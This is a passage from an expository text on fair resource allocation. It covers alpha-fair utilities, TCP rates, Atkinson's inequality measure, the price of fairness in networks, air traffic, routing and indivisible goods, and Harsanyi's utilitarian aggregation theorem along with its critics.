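No computer on the Internet solves this optimisation problem, but the network behaves roughly as if one did. Shah and Wischik start from a standard formula for TCP, in which a flow's rate is about $\sqrt{2}/(T\sqrt{q})$. Here $T$ is the round-trip time, the time a packet takes to arrive plus the time its acknowledgement takes to return, and $q$ is the fraction of packets lost along the route. Rearranged, the formula becomes

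$$\frac{2}{T^2 x^2} = q.$$

The left side is the slope of an alpha-fair utility with $\alpha = 2$ and weight $2/T^2$. Lost packets therefore act as the price did for agents with logarithmic rewards. A flow that crosses two links loses packets on both, so both prices apply to it.

If all three flows in the two-link example have the same round-trip time, TCP gives the long flow about 0.414. But a flow that crosses more links usually has a longer round-trip time. If the long flow's round-trip time is twice that of the others, its weight is a quarter of theirs and its rate falls to 0.261. One problem Mo and Walrand set out to fix was that TCP gave lower rates to connections with long round trips through several busy links.

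### When the curve makes no difference

Mo and Walrand show that when $N$ identical users share a single link with capacity $c$, every increasing, strictly concave utility function gives each user the same share, $c/N$. The logarithm, the square root and $-1/x$ therefore all lead to the same allocation. If the slopes of two users' utility functions differed at their current shares, the planner could raise total utility by moving capacity to the user with the steeper slope. So all the slopes must be equal at the optimum, and because a strictly concave function has any given slope at only one share, the shares must be equal too.

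The utility function at $\alpha = 0$ is a straight line, not strictly concave, so every full division of the link is equally good, including those that leave some users with nothing.

Users are "identical" if they need the same amount of the resource per unit delivered and have the same utility function, including its weight. The first condition fails at the mast and for the long flow. When weights differ, the shares on a single link are proportional to $p_i^{1/\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ shrinks the advantage of a higher weight. For example, weights of 1 and 4 give shares in the ratio 1 to 4 at $\alpha = 1$ and 1 to 2 at $\alpha = 2$.

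Mo and Walrand tested weights in a simulation of five connections sharing one bottleneck. In their method, each connection tries to keep a target number of its own packets waiting in the network, and at $\alpha = 1$ that target acts as its weight. When the targets were equal but the delays differed, the connections' throughputs ranged from 3,479 to 4,373 packets, compared with 2,159 to 6,723 under the version of TCP they tested. Jain's index is 0.99 for their method and 0.83 for TCP. When the targets were 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18, the last connection delivered 8 times as much as the first, close to the intended 9. With a single bottleneck and equal targets, any strictly concave utility function would give equal rates, but the ratio of 9 depends on the function, because the same weights at $\alpha = 2$ would give a ratio of 3.

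### Atkinson's measure of inequality

The economist Anthony Atkinson had used the same function for incomes in 1970. Creedy (2019) writes in *The Atkinson Inequality Measure and Inequality Aversion* that Atkinson drew on research about attitudes to risk, where the bend of a utility function describes how strongly a person dislikes gambles. In Atkinson's version, the bend describes how strongly the person judging the incomes dislikes inequality, not how much each person enjoys money. This distinction matters when someone calls the sum of the utilities social welfare. Aaberge et al. (2017) credit Serge-Christophe Kolm with reaching similar ideas independently.

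Atkinson's measure uses the *equally distributed equivalent*, which is the income that would give the same social welfare as the actual incomes if everyone received it. Inequality is the fraction by which this falls short of the average income. Suppose two people have incomes of 64 and 9, an average of 36.5. If utility is the square root of income, their utilities are 8 and 3. Two incomes of 30.25 would give the same total utility, because the square root of 30.25 is 5.5. Measured inequality is $1 - 30.25/36.5$, or 0.17, so a judge using this utility function would give up 17 percent of total income to have the rest shared equally. At $\alpha = 1$ the figure is 34 percent, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is 57 percent.

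The ranking of two distributions can also reverse as the parameter grows. Creedy takes eight people with incomes of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 300, 500 and 1,000, then lowers the 5 to 4 and raises the 10 to 15. This reduces measured inequality if the parameter is below 1.55 and increases it if above, because a judge with a stronger aversion to inequality gives more weight to the poorest person's loss. Atkinson's original paper showed that countries can change places in an inequality ranking for the same reason. Creedy concludes that anyone assessing a tax reform should try a range of values, since using only one or two could be misleading.

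### Axioms for measuring equality

Lan, Kao and colleagues (2010), in *An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation*, started with five properties that a measure of equality should have and worked out which measures have them. As Tsang and Shehadeh (2022) restate them in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures*, these axioms amount to the following.

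1. A small change in the shares changes the measure only slightly.
2. Multiplying every share by the same number doesn't change the measure.
3. If all shares are equal, adding one more agent makes a negligible relative difference once there are many agents.
4. The measure for a whole population equals the measure for the totals of two subgroups, multiplied by an average of the measures within them.
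5. With two agents, the measure falls as the gap between them grows.

The fourth axiom leaves open which kind of average to use. Lan and colleagues worked out a family based on power functions. If $s_i$ is agent $i$'s fraction of the total, the family is

$$h_\beta = \operatorname{sgn}(1-\beta)\left[\sum_i s_i^{\,1-\beta}\right]^{1/\beta},$$

where sgn is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. At $\beta = -1$ this is Jain's index multiplied by the number of agents.

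Shares of 1, 3 and 4 illustrate the fourth axiom at $\beta = -1$. The whole set scores $64/26$, or 2.46. If the first two agents form one group and the third is alone, the groups score 1.6 and 1, and their totals of 4 and 4 score 2. The average in this case is the harmonic mean of the two group scores, which is 1.23. Multiplying it by 2 gives 2.46, the same score as the whole set.

The second axiom is the most debatable because it makes the measure relative, so shares of 1 and 2 count as much less equal than shares of 101 and 102. The gap between the largest and smallest share, an absolute measure called the range, is 1 in both cases. Tsang and Shehadeh, whose framework starts from absolute measures, say there is no consensus about which kind is better.

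### Equality multiplied by total output

Every measure that satisfies the second axiom, including Jain's index, does not depend on the total amount being shared, so it is a bad objective by itself. Maximizing it can also lead a planner to reject a change that benefits some users and harms none.

Suppose the second of the two links has capacity 2 instead of 1. The planner can give all three flows a rate of 1/2, which makes Jain's index 1 but leaves half of the larger link idle. The planner could instead raise the short flow on that link to 1.5 without slowing the other two, which gives the max-min fair allocation. But this lowers Jain's index to 0.76, so a planner who maximised the index would leave the capacity unused.

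Legrand and Touati (2007) prove in *How to measure efficiency?* that if any index can fall when some agents gain and none lose, maximising it will sometimes choose an allocation that isn't Pareto efficient. In their proof, the planner chooses between two allocations, one from before such a gain and one from after it. Alpha-fair utility avoids the problem because a gain that harms no one always increases the sum of utilities.

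Lan and colleagues' family shows how the two kinds of objective fit together. Joe-Wong, Sen and colleagues (2012), in *Multi-Resource Allocation*, write the combined score as

$$h_\beta \times \left(\sum_i x_i\right)^{\lambda},$$

where the first factor measures equality and the second rewards total output. If $\beta = \alpha$ and $\lambda = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$, the totals inside the equality factor cancel against the second factor. What remains ranks allocations exactly as alpha-fair utility does. (The case $\alpha = 1$ has to be taken as a limit.)

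The square root is the simplest case because $\alpha = 1/2$ makes $\lambda$ equal to 1. At the radio mast, the score is the equality factor times total output.

| Near and far rates | Equality factor | Total output | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 and 5 | 1.47 | 85 | 125 |
| 64 and 9 | 1.66 | 73 | 121 |
| 20 and 20 | 2 | 40 | 80 |

Each product is the square of the sum of the rates' square roots. For rates of 64 and 9, it is (8 + 3)² = 121. The equality factor also equals the number of agents times one minus Atkinson's measure of inequality, or 2 × (1 − 0.17) for these rates.

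A designer can change $\lambda$ separately. With $\lambda = 2$, the best split gives the near user about 93 percent of the mast's time instead of 80, and with $\lambda = 1/2$ it gives about 55 percent. But a lower value brings back the earlier problem when there are many agents. Suppose one agent has 100 and a hundred others have 0.25 each. With $\lambda = 1/2$, raising the first agent to 121 lowers the score from 322 to 308, although nobody loses anything. For this equality factor, 1 is the smallest $\lambda$ that prevents such cases for any number of agents. The square root therefore gives its measure of equality the most weight possible without the score ever falling when one agent gains and nobody loses.

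### What happens when capacity grows

Many other functions are concave, and so far the main argument for the alpha-fair ones has been convenience. Borst, Walton and Zwart (2012), in *Network iso-elasticity and weighted α-fairness*, give a stronger reason. If every link in a network doubles in capacity, it seems natural for every flow's rate to double too. They prove that in many settings only weighted alpha-fair utilities have this property, including when a long flow crosses several links, each shared with a short flow.

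The function $\log(1+x)$ is increasing and strictly concave, and it resembles $\log x$, but the share it gives a flow can depend on link capacity. On two links of capacity $c$, it gives the long flow a rate of $(c-1)/3$ when $c$ is at least 1. The long flow gets nothing at capacity 1, 17 percent of each link at capacity 2, and 30 percent at capacity 10, while under $\log x$ it always gets a third. Changing the unit of measurement has the same effect as changing the capacity. If an engineer enters a link of 1 gigabit per second as 1,000 megabits per second, the long flow's share under $\log(1+x)$ rises from zero to almost exactly a third.

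The proof starts from the fact that, at the best allocation, the slope of the long flow's utility function equals the sum of the slopes of the short flows' utility functions. For the same proportions to stay best after all rates grow by a factor $a$, this equality must still hold, whatever the original rates were. Borst and colleagues show that this is possible only if scaling multiplies every slope by the same number, $U'(ax) = b_a U'(x)$. The only decreasing slopes with this property are powers of $x$, and a slope of $w x^{-\alpha}$ belongs to a weighted alpha-fair utility. Agents may have different weights $w$ but must all have the same $\alpha$.

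The theorem gives no reason to choose one value of $\alpha$ or one set of weights over another, and its premise won't suit every resource. For example, if a river's flow doubled, a planner who kept the shares proportional would send 60 units of water to the farmer who can use only 30.

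## Does a fairer allocation always lower total output?

Making an already fair allocation fairer sometimes raises total output, although many engineers came to treat fairness and output as opposites because of examples like the two links that three flows share. Going from α = 0 to max-min fairness there cuts total output from 2 to 1.5. Setting α = 0 maximizes total output, so a fair allocation can at best match it, but the size of the loss varies widely.

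### The price of fairness

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, measured the loss as a fraction of the greatest possible total:

$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{\text{greatest total} - \text{total under the fair allocation}}{\text{greatest total}}.$$

The totals here are sums of utilities before the planner applies a fairness function such as the logarithm. When utility is a data rate, this sum is total output. On the two links, total output is 17 percent below its maximum under proportional fairness and 25 percent below it under max-min fairness.

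The paper's main results are limits on how high the price can go when $n$ agents share a resource. They rest on three assumptions. Utilities are bounded and never negative, any mixture of two feasible allocations is also feasible, and every agent would reach the same utility if the planner served it as well as possible and ignored the others. Under these assumptions, the price is at most

$$1 - \frac{2\sqrt{n}-1}{n} \ \text{ for proportional fairness,} \qquad 1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2} \ \text{ for max-min fairness.}$$

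Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, extended the result to every positive α. The general limit is

$$1 - \min_{1 \le x \le n} \frac{x^{1+1/\alpha} + n - x}{x^{1+1/\alpha} + (n-x)\,x},$$

which gives these values:

| α | 2 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6.8% | 33.7% | 64.3% |
| 1 | 8.6% | 46.8% | 81.0% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 56.3% | 90.0% |
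| ∞ | 11.1% | 66.9% | 96.1% |

The loss grows with $n$ because a larger group can include more agents that use a lot of the resource per unit of output. For example, three links of capacity 1 might each carry a short flow of its own, while six long flows cross all three links. Total output is highest, at 3, when the long flows get nothing. Proportional fairness gives each long flow 1/9 and each short flow 1/3, for a total of 1.67. This loss of 44 percent is the maximum for nine agents. With 100 agents, the worst case has ten links and 90 long flows. The long flows take up 90 percent of every link, and each unit they carry displaces ten units of short traffic.

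For proportional fairness, the 2011 formula is exact only when $n$ is a perfect square. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, worked out the true worst case for other numbers of agents. The 2025 version of their paper gives a worst-case loss of 6.7 percent for two agents, compared with 8.6 percent from the formula. For ten agents the correction is only about a tenth of a percentage point. For three agents the worst case is 16.7 percent, which is the loss in the standard textbook example with two links. That example's 25 percent loss under max-min fairness is also the worst case for three agents.

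The assumption of equal best-case utilities matters more than that correction. At the radio mast, the near user could get 100 megabits per second and the far user only 25. Proportional fairness gives them 50 and 12.5, which is 37.5 percent below the maximum total output. That loss is over four times the limit for two agents with equal best cases, and it is the worst possible when one agent's best case is four times the other's. With $n$ users the loss can approach $1 - 1/n$, because proportional fairness splits the mast's time equally even if one user has a strong signal and the others get almost nothing through.

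If we instead measure each rate as a fraction of that user's best rate, each user scores 1/2. The scores add to 1, and no other split of the mast's time gives a higher sum. The price of fairness is now zero, although the users receive the same data as before. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* allows this rescaling when utilities only describe preferences, but not when they measure something with its own unit, such as money or years of life after a kidney transplant.

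### Sharing out flight delays

Besides worst cases, the 2012 paper estimates what would happen in air traffic control. When bad weather reduces capacity, the US Federal Aviation Administration allocates landing and take-off slots in the order of the original schedule. Researchers had proposed optimisation models that would cut total delay by close to 10 percent, but the agency had adopted none of them. A main reason was that the models did nothing to share the gains among the airlines.

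Bertsimas and colleagues modelled four airlines with about 4,000 flights a day at 54 airports, using records from two days of severe weather. An airline's utility is the minutes of delay it saves compared with the current rule, and a minute of delay in the air counts as 1.5 minutes of delay on the ground. The results for 13 May 2005 were as follows.

| α | Airline 1 | Airlines 2 and 3, each | Airline 4 | Total saved | Price of fairness |
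|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 990 | 2,250 | 4,230 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 802.5 | 862.5 | 1,492.5 | 4,020 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 892.5 | 922.5 | 1,215 | 3,952.5 | 6.6% |
| 2 | 930 | 945 | 1,087.5 | 3,907.5 | 7.6% |
| ∞ | 967.5 | 967.5 | 967.5 | 3,870 | 8.5% |

The plan that saves the most time (α = 0) saves Airline 1 none. Equalizing the savings reduces the total by 8.5 percent, far below the worst case of 36 percent for four agents. Most of the change happens at low values of α. At α = 1/2, Airline 1 already saves 802.5 minutes, and the total is only 5 percent lower. On the other day, 27 July 2006, two of the four airlines save no time at α = 0, and equalizing the savings reduces the total by 5.6 percent.

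How much a fairer allocation reduces total savings depends heavily on what the planner counts. Airlines 3 and 4 carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the other two, so a minute saved on one of their flights helps more people. When the researchers weighted delays by passengers, giving the airlines equal savings on the May day reduced the total by 31 percent.

Bertsimas and colleagues also measure the reverse loss, the price of efficiency, which is the fraction by which the smallest utility falls short of what max-min fairness would achieve. With four agents, α = 2 makes the two worst cases roughly equal, at about 30 percent each. On the May day, that choice would have left the total 7.6 percent below its maximum and the smallest saving about 4 percent below its own. They recommend choosing α from the worst cases, because airlines would argue over which past days to use as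 a guide. That is politically sensible but cautious. A manager who refused to risk losing more than 20 percent of the total would stop at an α of about 1/2, although full equality would have reduced the total by well under 20 percent on that day.

These figures come from a model run on two days, not from a trial. Still, they suggest that the loss from fairness in real problems can be much smaller than in the worst case, at least when the agents are of similar size. According to *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, Dickerson and colleagues (2014) also found a small loss in the standard model of kidney exchange.

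### When a fairer allocation raises output

In every example so far, output falls steadily as α rises. Wang (2005), in *A Theoretical Study of Internet Congestion Control*, asked whether this always happens. Working with Ao Tang and Steven Low, Wang found an exact condition for it and a network that is a counterexample. They published these results as a paper in 2006.

The condition is easiest to see when every link is full and carries a short flow that uses no other link. If a long flow that crosses $k$ links gains one unit, then $k$ short flows lose one unit each, so total output falls by $k - 1$. Write $x_j$ for the rate of long flow $j$ and $k_j$ for the number of links it crosses. As α rises, total output $T$ changes at the rate

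$$\frac{dT}{d\alpha} = -\sum_j (k_j - 1)\, \frac{dx_j}{d\alpha}.$$

Total output therefore falls if the sum of the long flows' changes, each weighted by $k_j - 1$, is positive, and rises if that sum is negative.

What remains is to find out which long flows grow. Wang's general formula is

$$\frac{dT}{d\alpha} = -\beta^{T} A^{-1} \mu.$$

A swap is a long flow's gain together with the losses it forces on short flows. The vector $\beta$ lists the output lost per unit of each swap, and $\mu$ measures how strongly a rise in α favours each swap by itself. The matrix $A$ comes from the curvature of the utility functions and accounts for how swaps interfere with each other when they use the same links. As α rises, output falls or stays level exactly when $\beta^{T} A^{-1} \mu$ is zero or more.

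Wang proves that if every link has its own short flow, no entry of $\mu$ is negative. A higher α would favour any long flow that was the only one in the network. Raising α therefore can't increase total output when there is a single long flow. The same is true when there are two long flows that cross the same number of links. The examples that had convinced people of the trade-off all fit one of these two cases.

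Wang needed two competing long flows of different lengths to break the pattern. The network has five links in a row. Links 1 and 2 have capacity 10, and links 3, 4 and 5 have capacity 1,000. Each link carries its own short flow. One long flow crosses links 1 and 2, and the other crosses links 2, 3, 4 and 5, so they share link 2. Solving for the best rates gives the following.

| α | Flow on links 1–2 | Flow on links 2–5 | Total output |
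|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,020 |
| 1 | 2.51 | 3.73 | 3,006.3 |
| 2 | 3.09 | 3.45 | 3,006.5 |
| ∞ | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3,006.7 |

As α increases, total output falls until α is about 0.95 and rises from there on. Between α = 1 and max-min fairness, the two-link flow gains about 0.8, which lowers total output by 0.8. The four-link flow loses about 0.4, which frees capacity on four links and raises total output by about 1.2.

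According to Wang, a higher α helps the flows that face the highest total of link prices, which are not always the longest flows, as is usually assumed. The price of a link is what one more unit of its capacity would add to total utility. At α = 1, the prices of links 1 and 2 are about 0.13 and 0.27, while the three large links have so much capacity that each has a price of about 0.001. The two-link flow therefore faces a total price of 0.40, and the four-link flow only 0.27. As α rises, the planner favours the two-link flow, even though it is shorter.

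The gain in this example is small, about 0.35 units out of 3,006, or roughly 0.01 percent. It recovers only a small part of the 13.7 units lost between α = 0 and α = 1. Wang did not know whether larger gains are possible in other networks. The thesis proves that for any positive value of α, however small, there is a network whose output keeps rising as α increases beyond that value. Wang also suspected that the usual belief that fairness lowers output might be wrong more often than right, because real networks have many more flows than bottleneck links, but offered no measurements. The counterexample therefore disproves the general rule, but it does not show that engineers can expect more fairness to raise output.

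### More capacity, less output

The planner in these examples maximises total utility rather than total output. Even when α stays fixed, improving the network can therefore raise total utility while lowering total output.

One of Wang's examples has four large links and one small one. Each large link carries its own short flow. One long flow crosses large links 1 and 2 and then the small link, and another crosses large links 3 and 4 and then the small link. Suppose the large links have capacity 10 and the small one has capacity 2. For any α of at least 1/2, the small link limits the long flows, so each long flow gets 1 and each short flow gets 9, for a total output of 38.

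If the small link's capacity increases to 3, each long flow rises to 1.5 and each short flow falls to 8.5, so total output drops to 37. The long flows together carry one more unit, but this displaces two units of short traffic. Total logarithmic utility still rises, from 8.79 to 9.37, because adding half a unit to a flow of 1 changes its logarithm much more than subtracting half a unit from a flow of 9.

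Enlarging every link can lower total output too. Another of Wang's networks has ten links, three of capacity 2 and seven of capacity 10. Under max-min fairness, its total output is 55, but this falls to 54 if every link gains 2 units of capacity. Alpha-fair rates scale with capacity, though, so if every link grows by the same *percentage*, output does too. Output also can't fall when the network has only two bottleneck links.

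The result resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey longer because drivers choose their own routes. In Wang's networks, however, nobody chooses a route, every allocation is Pareto efficient, and the new capacity helps some flows while hurting others. The paradox arises only because the planner is asked to maximise one total and then judged by another. Under a fair sharing rule, some upgrades would reduce the income of an operator paid per unit of traffic, so such an operator should check which links to upgrade.

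### Sharing a channel without a schedule

The limits on the price of fairness assume that mixtures of feasible allocations are also feasible, which isn't true for some technologies. Slotted Aloha, an early protocol for radio channels, divides time into slots, and each user transmits in a slot with a fixed probability. A transmission gets through only if nobody else transmits in that slot.

With two users, the greatest total output is one success per slot, which requires one user to transmit always and the other never. If they must have equal shares, output is highest when each transmits at random half the time. Each user then succeeds in a quarter of the slots, and total output is 1/2. The price of fairness is therefore 50 percent, compared with at most 11 percent when mixtures are possible. The loss is entirely due to the lack of a schedule, because if the users could take turns, each would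 succeed in half the slots and total output would still be one success per slot.

With $n$ users and equal shares, total output is at best $(1-1/n)^{n-1}$, which falls towards 0.37 as $n$ grows. Equal sharing therefore loses at most about 63 percent of the maximum output. This maximum loss is smaller than for large groups on a network, because each user here takes the same amount of the resource to serve.

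Raising α also no longer makes the allocation gradually more equal. For two users, the efficient pairs of success rates are those with $\sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2} = 1$. At α = 1/2 the planner maximises this sum, so every efficient pair is equally good. Below 1/2, the best allocation gives one user everything, and above 1/2 it gives both users the same rate. A designer who wanted something in between, such as rates of 0.64 and 0.04, couldn't single it out by adjusting α and would have to set the transmission probabilities directly.

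### Goods that can't be divided

Items that can't be divided create a similar difficulty, because equal shares may not exist. Researchers have therefore relaxed proportionality, the requirement that each agent get at least its share of what it thinks everything is worth. *Settling PROPm and PROPavg in Graphical Resource Allocation* (Li, Sun and Wang, 2026) studies cases where each item has only two possible recipients, as when only two instructors are qualified to teach a course.

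Under their rule, PROPm, each agent must get at least half the value it places on the items it could receive, or reach half if one item it lost were added. That item is the one the agent values most among the least valuable items it lost to each rival. Li and colleagues prove that such an allocation always exists, and that the greatest total utility is at most twice the best total the rule permits. The worst-case ratio between these totals, called the price of PROPm, is "exactly 2", so the rule can lower total utility by up to half.

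Two agents are enough to get close to that limit. Suppose 100 items are worth 1 each to agent A and 0.01 each to agent B. Giving A everything produces the highest total utility, 100. PROPm requires B to get 49 items, because one more would give it half. That leaves A with 51, and total utility falls to about 51.5.

To prove that the loss can't exceed half of the greatest possible total, Li and colleagues construct a PROPm allocation that still satisfies the rule if every contested item goes to the other candidate instead. Across the two versions, each contested item goes once to each candidate, so the two totals add up to at least the greatest possible total. The better version must therefore reach at least half of it.

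A constant limit like this is unusual. When any item can go to any agent, even the weaker rule PROP1, which lets an agent count any one item it didn't receive toward its fair share, can reduce total utility by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{n}$. The loss from proportional fairness for divisible goods grows at the same rate. Letting only two agents have a claim on each item keeps the loss down.

The PROPm rule has drawbacks that the ratio doesn't measure. Li and colleagues show that in some cases every PROPm allocation is Pareto inefficient, meaning another allocation would help someone and hurt nobody. Finding the PROPm allocation with the greatest total utility is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

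### Traffic with a cap on unfairness

On roads, efficiency can be measured by total travel time, where lower is better. Suppose two roads connect the same towns. One always takes 60 minutes. The other takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it and proportionally less if fewer do. Average travel time is lowest, at 45 minutes, when half the drivers use each road, but then half of them take 30 minutes and the other half take 60. All drivers have the same travel time only if they all take the same road, and either road then takes 60 minutes. Compared with the even split, this raises total travel time by a third and shortens no driver's trip.

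A planner can avoid this by capping unfairness instead of removing it. The usual measure, loaded unfairness, divides the time on the slowest route in use by the time on the fastest one for the same trip. Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the *average* time by the fastest in *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*. They argue that a few drivers on a very slow route can make the usual measure high even when everyone else does well. In the example, the 45-minute plan scores 2 on the usual measure and 1.5 on theirs.

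If the usual measure of unfairness is capped at 1.2, the planner has to send 83 percent of drivers down the second road, and the average trip takes 51.7 minutes. If average unfairness is capped at 1.2 instead, 64 percent is enough, and the average trip takes 46.2 minutes. Su and colleagues prove that capping average unfairness allows a lower total travel time in general, though on some networks the two measures can give the same total.

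Some of that saving comes from a looser standard. Under the average cap of 1.2, drivers on the slower road take 1.56 times as long as the others, which the usual measure would forbid at the same cap. A planner who switches measures should therefore reconsider the cap too. The average measure is also less lenient when roads are crowded. If ten times as many drivers make the trip and the second road slows down at the same rate per car, the best plan puts only 5 percent of drivers on the second road. The average unfairness is then 1.95, close to the usual measure's 2, because almost everyone is on the slow road.

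## When does maximising the sum of utilities maximise social welfare?

At the radio mast, measuring each user's data rate as a fraction of that user's best rate reduced the price of fairness to zero. A change of units can also change which allocation gives the greatest total utility. Suppose agents A and B split one unit of a resource. A turns it into utility at a rate of 4 and B at a rate of 1, so total utility is greatest when A has everything. If we then measure B's utility in units ten times smaller, B's rate becomes 10 and total utility is greatest when B has everything, although neither agent's preferences have changed.

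The product of the two utilities doesn't have this problem. If A's share is $x$, the product is $4x(1-x)$ with the original units and $40x(1-x)$ with the new ones. Both are greatest at $x = 1/2$. But the share that maximises the product depends on where each agent's utility scale has its zero, as the following table shows. Each entry is the share that A receives.

| Change to the utilities | Greatest sum | Greatest product | Greatest minimum |
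|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Multiply B's by 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 5/7 |
| Add 1 to B's | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| Take the square root of both | 4/5 | 1/2 | 1/5 |

A planner who adds utilities therefore assumes that a gain of 1 represents the same benefit to A as to B. Even if it does, the planner needs a reason to maximise the sum instead of, say, the smaller of the two utilities.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

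The economist John Harsanyi offered a reason in 1955, starting from how people choose between risky prospects. Suppose a wheat farmer is indifferent between half a season's water for certain and an 80 percent chance of a full season's water with a 20 percent chance of none. If full water has utility 1 and no water has utility 0, half has utility 0.8. Numbers found this way are called von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. If a person's preferences are consistent enough to be represented by such utilities, that person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

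The main consistency condition is the independence axiom. If one prospect is better than another, it stays better when we mix each with the same chance of a third prospect.

The theorem has three premises.

1. Each individual's preferences over lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Society's ranking of lotteries obeys them too.
3. If a lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for society. If it is also better for someone, it is better for society.

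The conclusion is that society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities,

$$W = w_1 u_1 + \dots + w_n u_n,$$

with every weight positive. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, note that Harsanyi's original proof was incomplete, but later authors supplied rigorous ones.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs almost no mathematics. We can apply it to the wheat farmer and a rice farmer, for whom half a season's water has utility 0.5. Society's scale runs from 0, when neither farmer has any water, to 1, when both have a full season's. The proof uses two coin flips.

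- **Together:** on heads both farmers get half a season's water, and on tails neither gets any.
- **Apart:** on heads only the wheat farmer gets half a season's water, and on tails only the rice farmer does.

Either way, each farmer has a 50 percent chance of half a season's water. Both farmers are indifferent between the flips, so by the third premise society is too. The flip that gives water to both farmers or neither has half the social value of giving it to both. The flip that gives water to only one of them has half the value of giving it to the wheat farmer alone, plus half the value of giving it to the rice farmer alone. The value of giving water to both must therefore equal the sum of the values of giving it to each alone.

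We still need to find the separate values. The wheat farmer is indifferent between half a season's water and an 80 percent chance of a full season's. If the rice farmer has none in either case, society is indifferent too. So the social value of giving the wheat farmer half a season's water is $0.8w_1$, where $w_1$ is the value of giving that farmer alone a full season's water. By the same argument, the rice farmer contributes $0.5w_2$, and the total is $0.8w_1 + 0.5w_2$.

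An egalitarian would object to the step with the two coin flips. One flip always leaves the farmers equal and the other never does, yet society has to be indifferent between them. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that anyone who thinks equality matters in itself has a principled reason to reject the third premise for lotteries.

The premise is also doubtful when people disagree about the odds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, two people want to fight a duel because each overestimates their own chance of winning, so their unanimity is a poor reason to think the duel is good for them.

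### What the theorem leaves open

The premises don't determine the weights. Suppose there is only enough water for one full season, and the weights are 0.4 for the wheat farmer and 0.6 for the rice farmer. Giving each farmer half scores 0.62, more than giving everything to the wheat farmer (0.4) or to the rice farmer (0.6). With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, giving everything to the wheat farmer scores 0.9, more than an equal split (0.77). A planner using either set of weights satisfies all three premises.

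We could remove the weights by changing units, since the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. If we multiply the wheat farmer's utilities by 0.9 and the rice farmer's by 0.1, the planner ranks outcomes by a plain sum, but still favours the wheat farmer as much as before. Equal weights show equal treatment only if we already have a way to compare the two farmers' gains, and lotteries that each farmer evaluates alone don't provide one. Greaves accepts this criticism of Harsanyi, who seemed to claim that social welfare is the unweighted sum of utilities.

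The philosopher John Broome thinks we can use the theorem to compare people, as Nebel explains in a forum comment. When we judge that a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, we are also judging that it is the greater benefit. This gives the comparison a clear meaning, but it makes unequal weights impossible. A planner with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 could answer a charge of favouritism by saying that the wheat farmer gains nine times as much.

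### Diamond's objection about fair lotteries

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that society's ranking should obey the independence axiom. Suppose two people have equal claims to one indivisible item. The government can give it to the first person or flip a coin to decide who gets it. If society ranks the two possible outcomes equally, the independence axiom implies that flipping the coin is no better than giving the item to the first person. Many people think the coin flip is better because it gives both people a chance.

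One reply is that a planner who follows this reasoning would never stop flipping the coin. Once it has landed, one person is about to get the item and the other has no chance, so fairness seems to call for another flip. Epstein and Segal answer that the planner should remember the first flip, because the loser has already had a fair chance and no longer has an equal claim.

They illustrate the point with two people, one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to either person, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. The planner maximises the product of the two expected utilities. The best plan is to flip a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, which gives each an expected utility of 7. After the flip, the winner has 12 and the loser 2. A planner who started afresh would now give all the money to the loser, since 10 × 3 is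 more than 12 × 2. But if the planner did this whoever won, each person's expected utility before the flip would be only 6.5, so sticking to the original plan is better for both.

Harsanyi also argued that official lotteries are unnecessary because the accidents of birth and life history already amount to a natural lottery. Epstein and Segal agree that a second lottery may add nothing if the first was fair. However, their theory doesn't specify which past lotteries count, so a planner still has to decide whether to count the accident of birth.

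They also prove a rival theorem. It drops independence for society and assumes instead that a fair coin flip between two equally good options is better than either, provided that some people prefer one and some the other. It also assumes that a flip with odds of 1/3 and 2/3 is as good as one with the odds reversed. Together with the Pareto and continuity conditions, these assumptions imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of expected utilities. For two people treated alike, one such function is

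$$W = \lambda(u_1^2 + u_2^2) + 2u_1u_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda < 1.$$

At $\lambda = 1/2$, giving the item to one person scores 0.5 and flipping a coin scores 0.75. At $\lambda = 1$, the function would be the square of the sum, and the two policies would tie. At $\lambda = 0$, it is twice the product of the utilities. So the sum follows from Harsanyi's premises, but someone who values fair chances can consistently reject one of those premises and get a different welfare function.

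### Do utilities from lotteries measure welfare?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, about what the conclusion means even if the premises hold. Utilitarians want to maximise the sum of people's welfare, meaning how well their lives go. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities describe how people choose between lotteries, and the theorem does not show that these utilities measure welfare.

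Suppose that each person's utility from lotteries is the square root of their welfare. A planner who follows the theorem adds up these utilities, and so prefers welfare levels of 4 and 4 to levels of 9 and 0, because 2 + 2 is more than 3 + 0. A utilitarian in the original sense adds up welfare itself, and so prefers 9 and 0, because 9 is more than 8.

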